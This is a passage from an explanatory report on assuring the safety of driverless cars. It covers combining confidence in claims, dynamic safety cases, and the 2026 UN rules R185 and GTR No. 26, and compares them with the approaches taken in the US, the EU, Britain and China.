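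Statistics can measure chance and imprecision. Judging whether the evidence is complete, or whether anyone understands the causes of failure, depends much more on expert opinion. Burton and Herd suggest reducing these doubts by making the claim easier to support. Developers could restrict where the car drives, collect more observations on the road, or require the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. But detecting every obstacle wouldn't be enough for the car to predict who might run into the road.

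An assessor can combine the doubts into one number by multiplying the confidence in each claim, but the result is correct only if the claims are independent. If each of the five claims in the pedestrian case has a 90% chance of being true, the product is 59%. If the claims could all be false for the same reason, such as a badly described ODD, the chance that all five are true could be as high as 90%. If no two of them could be false together, it would be 50%. None of these figures accounts for the parked van, which no claim covered.

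Multiplying the probabilities of individual claims also gives misleading results for safety cases with many claims. If each of 150 claims were 99% likely to be true, the product would be only 22%, even though many of the claims might hardly affect safety. Belle and colleagues distinguish claims that must all be true from claims that each provide separate support. If two independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, the argument has an 81% chance of holding when it needs both and a 99% chance when either is enough.

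The percentages may not measure the same thing. A 95% confidence level from a road test describes how rarely an unsafe car would pass, but an expert who is 95% sure that the test data are representative is stating a personal belief. Burton and Herd note that several mathematical methods can combine confidence, including Bayesian ones, but all need reliable starting values, and choosing those involves subjective judgement.

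### When a claim stops being true

A claim that was well supported at release can become false later. Paterson and colleagues describe this happening with an AI system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. After deployment, users found a hazard the designers had missed, in which the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. This discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis.

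A dynamic safety case includes a plan for such discoveries. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to particular claims. Suppose a developer claims that its cars detect a pedestrian too late to stop in at most one of 100,000 encounters. Over 2 million encounters, the fleet should record no more than about 20 late detections. If it records 35, bad luck is a very unlikely explanation, and the developer should withdraw the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The count must include pedestrians the software never detected, so someone must also check a sample of the recordings independently.

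Other events should invalidate a claim without any calculation:

| Event | Claim that no longer has enough support |
|---|---|
| A car drives past a stopped school bus with its lights flashing | The cars always stop for school buses |
| Developers retrain the network | The test results describe the network in the car |
| Electric scooters become common in the city | The training data cover the usual road users |
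| The fleet doubles but the number of remote assistants doesn't | The old crash rate applies to the present service |

Burton and Herd say that developers may then have to restrict the system or take it out of service until they have a new argument. If observations instead reduce the uncertainty, developers may be able to relax some restrictions after reassessing the case. Either way, they need to check that an update that fixes one problem hasn't made another worse.

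Belle and colleagues want to update the safety case while the car is driving. If confidence fell below a threshold, the car could pull over or collect more sensor data to help engineers reprogram the learned model. They have not tested this proposal on a car. Like the monitors that detect unfamiliar conditions, it would probably work better for thick fog than for a single missed pedestrian.

### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

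The people who write a safety case usually want the product released, so they may look for evidence that it is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. Chen and colleagues cite a related criticism by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. GSN shows the structure of an argument but does little to help readers judge the evidence, and engineers sometimes use it to document decisions they have already made.

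In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died, even though the aircraft had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and that the case had missed serious dangers.

Independent review can counter this bias if the reviewers can examine the evidence and reject the conclusion. An audit of the company's procedures is not enough, because reviewers also need to know which tests the car failed and which doubts the developers accepted.

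Defeaters can help by making those doubts part of the case. For the pedestrian detector, a defeater might be that the test images contain too few people in dark clothes at dusk. The developer would then have to collect more images, restrict the ODD or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. A team could still record only the objections it can easily answer, and Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that remain in Assurance 2.0. It would be better to have people who don't benefit from an early release look for defeaters.

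There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Paterson and colleagues point to the use of safety cases in aviation, railways, defence and nuclear power, but wide use doesn't show how many accidents they have prevented. A direct test would compare similar fleets developed with and without safety cases. But deaths are so rare that detecting a 20% difference in death rates would take billions of miles of driving. Companies that write good safety cases may also be more careful in other ways, which would make it hard to tell what caused any difference.

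Safety performance indicators allow a more practical test. If developers publish their thresholds before release and report the results afterwards, outsiders can check whether the safety case's predictions were accurate. If a developer predicted at most 20 late detections and the car had 15, that would be some evidence that the developer understood how the car behaves, though it would not prove that writing the case made the car safer. A count of 35 would be evidence that the developer didn't understand the car's behaviour.

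## What do regulators accept while no method is agreed?

Regulators have to decide which driverless cars to allow on the roads, even though engineers haven't agreed on how to prove them safe. In much of the world, new rules require the manufacturer to argue that its automated driving system (ADS) is safe, and an authority judges the argument. The United States has no such federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

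### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (the GTR) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185), which both cover ADSs at Level 3 and above. They have the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

Japan's representative, who co-chairs the group that drafted the rules, told WP.29 in March that they depend less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring in service. His remarks are in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations.

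A safety management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to handle risk throughout a product's life. Auditors check, for example, that the company has a safety policy and the organisational structure to carry it out. It is much harder to audit how well these work. In July 2026 one proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, deleted a sentence about actively developing staff competence through structured training. Under the proposal, auditors would instead check that training plans exist and are maintained. Another proposal replaced "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". The stated aim was to streamline the text, but an auditor can confirm that a training plan exists without learning whether the staff would notice a dangerous fault.

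The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 already requires. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Under a June 2026 amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools. An assessor could then check that no evidence about perception comes from a simulator that is good enough only for testing planning.

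The authority can run its own confirmatory tests. According to draft guidance from spring 2026, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it may choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (ODD), and may test them in simulation. These tests can expose a false claim, but an authority cannot run nearly enough of them to establish a low failure rate.

The draft guidance also lists four ways to judge whether the manufacturer's own tests cover enough: by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and traffic rule. According to a footnote, none of them is sufficient alone. The guidance gives no figure for how much coverage is enough.

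SAE proposed requiring manufacturers to explain the root cause of any collision involving the ADS during testing. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show before approval that it had dealt with the cause. This is feasible for a modular system, in which engineers can often see whether perception or planning went wrong. Japan told the drafting group in October 2026 that such analysis is difficult for end-to-end systems and that their behaviour is hard to reproduce (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company could retrain the network until the car no longer hit anyone in that situation and still not know why the collision had happened.

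After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events, and the cars must record safety-related data. Authorities would also like warnings before crashes happen. The European Commission tested two simple indicators on data from a driving study with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead would identify the crash about 88% of the time and time to collision about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both signals are useful, but the data come from human driving, and because crashes are rare, the indicators have the same problem with false alarms as learned risk estimators.

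### Where the rules apply

The two treaties give the same requirements very different legal force:

| | R185 | GTR No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Parties | Include EU countries, Japan, South Korea and Britain | Include the United States, China and Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it | None until a country puts it into national law |
| Approval recognised abroad | Yes | No |

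R185 was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object, which means at least 13 of the 62. Blocking it is unlikely, since CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. A country may accept the regulation but decline to apply it.

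Countries that joined only the 1998 agreement have more freedom. Each party is expected to begin adopting some or all of the GTR, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). This matters because R185 does not bind the United States or China, which have large robotaxi fleets, with about 8,000 vehicles between them in 2025.

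Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the approval process in every country, but if the first authority accepts a weak safety case, the car can go on sale in the other countries that apply R185 without another technical review. Switzerland asked whether the authorities that receive an approved car must have the expertise that R185 demands, and Britain's representative answered that only the authority granting the approval needs it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

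### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, but none tests whether an automated driving system (ADS) yields to pedestrians. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (Inside Global Tech, May 2026), an article by lawyers at Covington, confirmed that no federal safety rule for ADSs was in force.

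A company needs an exemption from NHTSA in advance if its vehicle cannot meet one of the equipment standards. In July 2026 NHTSA granted one to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. A robotaxi may therefore need a federal exemption just because it has no steering wheel, while one with the same driving software and a steering wheel that nobody ever touches may need none.

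NHTSA is working on this mismatch. Its *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including those with an ADS. WP.29 faced a similar problem and adopted 92 amendments to older UN regulations alongside R185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such changes remove obstacles to unusual vehicles, but they provide no evidence about how well the vehicles drive.

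Once vehicles are on the road, NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and seek a recall. It opened an inquiry into Tesla's Cybercab in September 2026. This approach doesn't require a regulator to predict every danger, and a recall can reach a whole fleet through a software update. But someone has to notice the problem, and the update may not fix it. Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after an update intended to prevent it.

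On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on topics for new voluntary guidance, which may include safety cases, driving skills, remote assistance and testing methods. Comments are open until 31 July 2027, and NHTSA plans to release draft chapters before combining them into a final document. It has not proposed, as part of this work, to replace the current system with a binding test of driving behaviour. NHTSA (2026) has also sought to extend its crash-reporting programme for three years with reduced requirements.

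States have their own powers. California, for instance, issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### Different tests in the EU, Britain and China

The European Union has had rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. They require the manufacturer to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. Unlike the UN rules, they also give an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although a manufacturer may justify a different measure.

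At an average of 30 mph, one death per 10 million hours equals one death per 300 million miles, less than a third of the US rate for human drivers in 2025. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this rate would take about 30 million hours, or 900 million miles, without a death. A manufacturer therefore has to support the claim mainly with other evidence, but an assessor at least knows from the number what that evidence is meant to establish.

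Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for their use to make Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which laid the groundwork for the Act, also considered public bodies' duty to promote equality. That duty could matter if, for example, a car were safe on average but worse at detecting wheelchair users.

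China's representative told the UN working party that the country's rules build on the draft GTR but contain additional and more specific provisions. The resulting standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, becomes mandatory for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### One car, three verdicts

The phrases in these rules sound similar but can lead to different decisions. "No unreasonable risk" means that the remaining danger is acceptable, given what the manufacturer could reasonably foresee and prevent. "As safe as a competent and careful human" compares the car with a good driver. A "positive balance of risk" requires the technology to cause less harm overall than human driving, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving recommended this test in 2017. The UN rules combine the unreasonable-risk and careful-driver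 tests, while Britain's two aims combine the careful-driver test with something close to a positive balance of risk.

Suppose that an ADS and human drivers cause the following numbers of deaths per billion miles in the same city:

| People killed | Average drivers | Careful, competent drivers | ADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Pedestrians | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 |

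The ADS has a positive balance of risk because it causes four deaths instead of ten. It also causes fewer deaths in total than the careful drivers, but it kills three times as many pedestrians. Whether it passes the comparison with careful drivers depends on whether the assessor compares total deaths or deaths in particular kinds of driving.

Suppose two of the three pedestrians die because the network misses people in dark coats, and the manufacturer knows this and could prevent those deaths by making the car drive more slowly at night. An assessor could fairly call that risk unreasonable, even though the total number of deaths is low.

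If the authority rejected the car and average drivers replaced it, one fewer pedestrian would die per billion miles, but seven more people in vehicles would die. Someone who cares only about total deaths will want the car on the road at once. Others will share Koopman's worry about shifting risk from passengers to people outside the car, who in this case have not agreed to it. The better option in this example is to approve the car only for daytime driving until the manufacturer fixes the fault.

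Whether robotaxis reduce deaths overall also depends on which journeys they replace. Suppose they drive a billion miles a year, of which 300 million replace human driving and the rest replace train journeys with almost no deaths. Human drivers would have caused three deaths over their 300 million miles, and the robotaxis cause four over the full billion. More people die, even though the car is safer per mile than a careful driver. Britain's second aim is broad enough to cover this problem, but a test of the car alone would not detect it.

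### Widening permission step by step

The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), by the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, concludes that the world's roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practicable in the foreseeable future. It recommends defining where a system may drive, which skills it needs there, and which parts must be working. A car with a failed sensor might then be allowed to continue on slower roads. This resembles the conditional certificates that Fraunhofer proposed, but here an authority would approve the combinations of places, skills and working parts.

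Staged approval applies the same idea over time. A company might begin with a few cars on dry roads by day, then add night driving, rain and faster roads as evidence accumulates. Its main advantage is limiting the harm from a mistaken approval. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. Robotaxis five times as dangerous would have about two such crashes in a trial of 2 million miles, compared with about 13 in the first month of a 3,000-car fleet.

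A short trial also provides little evidence. Two million miles without a serious crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that the car is less than seven times as dangerous as human drivers. Each new stage adds conditions that the car has not yet met in service, so the evidence is always weakest for the permission the company is asking for. Evidence about those conditions has to come from simulations, track tests and supervised driving.

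Authorities should also be able to narrow a permission after granting it. If the cars began detecting pedestrians too late in rain, an authority could withdraw approval for driving in rain and leave the rest in place. For this to work under commercial pressure, the authority and the company need to agree on the threshold for withdrawal before the trial begins. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, supports adjusting the rules as evidence accumulates and calls operational experience the true test.

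Software updates complicate staged approval, just as they complicate road testing. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that authorities audit how a company manages its AI, including its data, training, testing and monitoring, partly so that updated models would not need a new approval each time. Frequent re-approval would delay urgent fixes, but authorities would still need the right to demand new tests when an update changes how the car responds to people.

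### Would two assessors agree?

Flexible rules suit a technology that changes quickly, and a fixed set of tests would encourage companies to tune their cars to pass it. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents the officials who license drivers and register vehicles, told NHTSA that it supported the GTR's emphasis on performance over prescription (AAMVA, 2026). However, an assessor then has to decide whether the performance is good enough.

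Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such laws more concrete. Legislators can specify metrics and checklists for manufacturers to meet, or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. For the hypothetical car above, a more precise definition could settle whether a lower total excuses more pedestrian deaths, but an assessor would still not know how many tests are enough.

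The UN guidance even lets manufacturers decide how to compare their systems with a human driver. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, and assessors are not to presume that one approach is better than another.

The choice of driver model can decide whether an ADS is judged better or worse than a careful human driver. Suppose a child steps out 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, and the ADS brakes but hits the child at 8 m/s. One manufacturer models a careful driver who reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 7 m/s². That driver stops after about 27 m and misses the child, so the ADS has done worse. If another manufacturer assumes the same braking but a reaction time of 1.5 s, its modelled driver hits the child at 11 m/s, and the ADS compares favourably.

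R185 also has gaps in its instructions to assessors. In September 2026 Britain pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment provision, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. The official guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, so authorities may start approving cars under R185 before they have the final version. WP.29's working party has approved a second phase of work, whose topics include end-to-end systems, with proposals due by January 2029.

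The working party has also set up workshops where authorities can compare how they interpret the rules. These first met in October 2026. Agreement could develop there case by case, without a fixed pass mark. To test whether authorities agree, the workshops could give several of them the same safety case and have each reach a verdict before seeing the others'. If they disagreed, manufacturers could apply to the most lenient authority, and every country that recognises its approvals would have to accept the approval.
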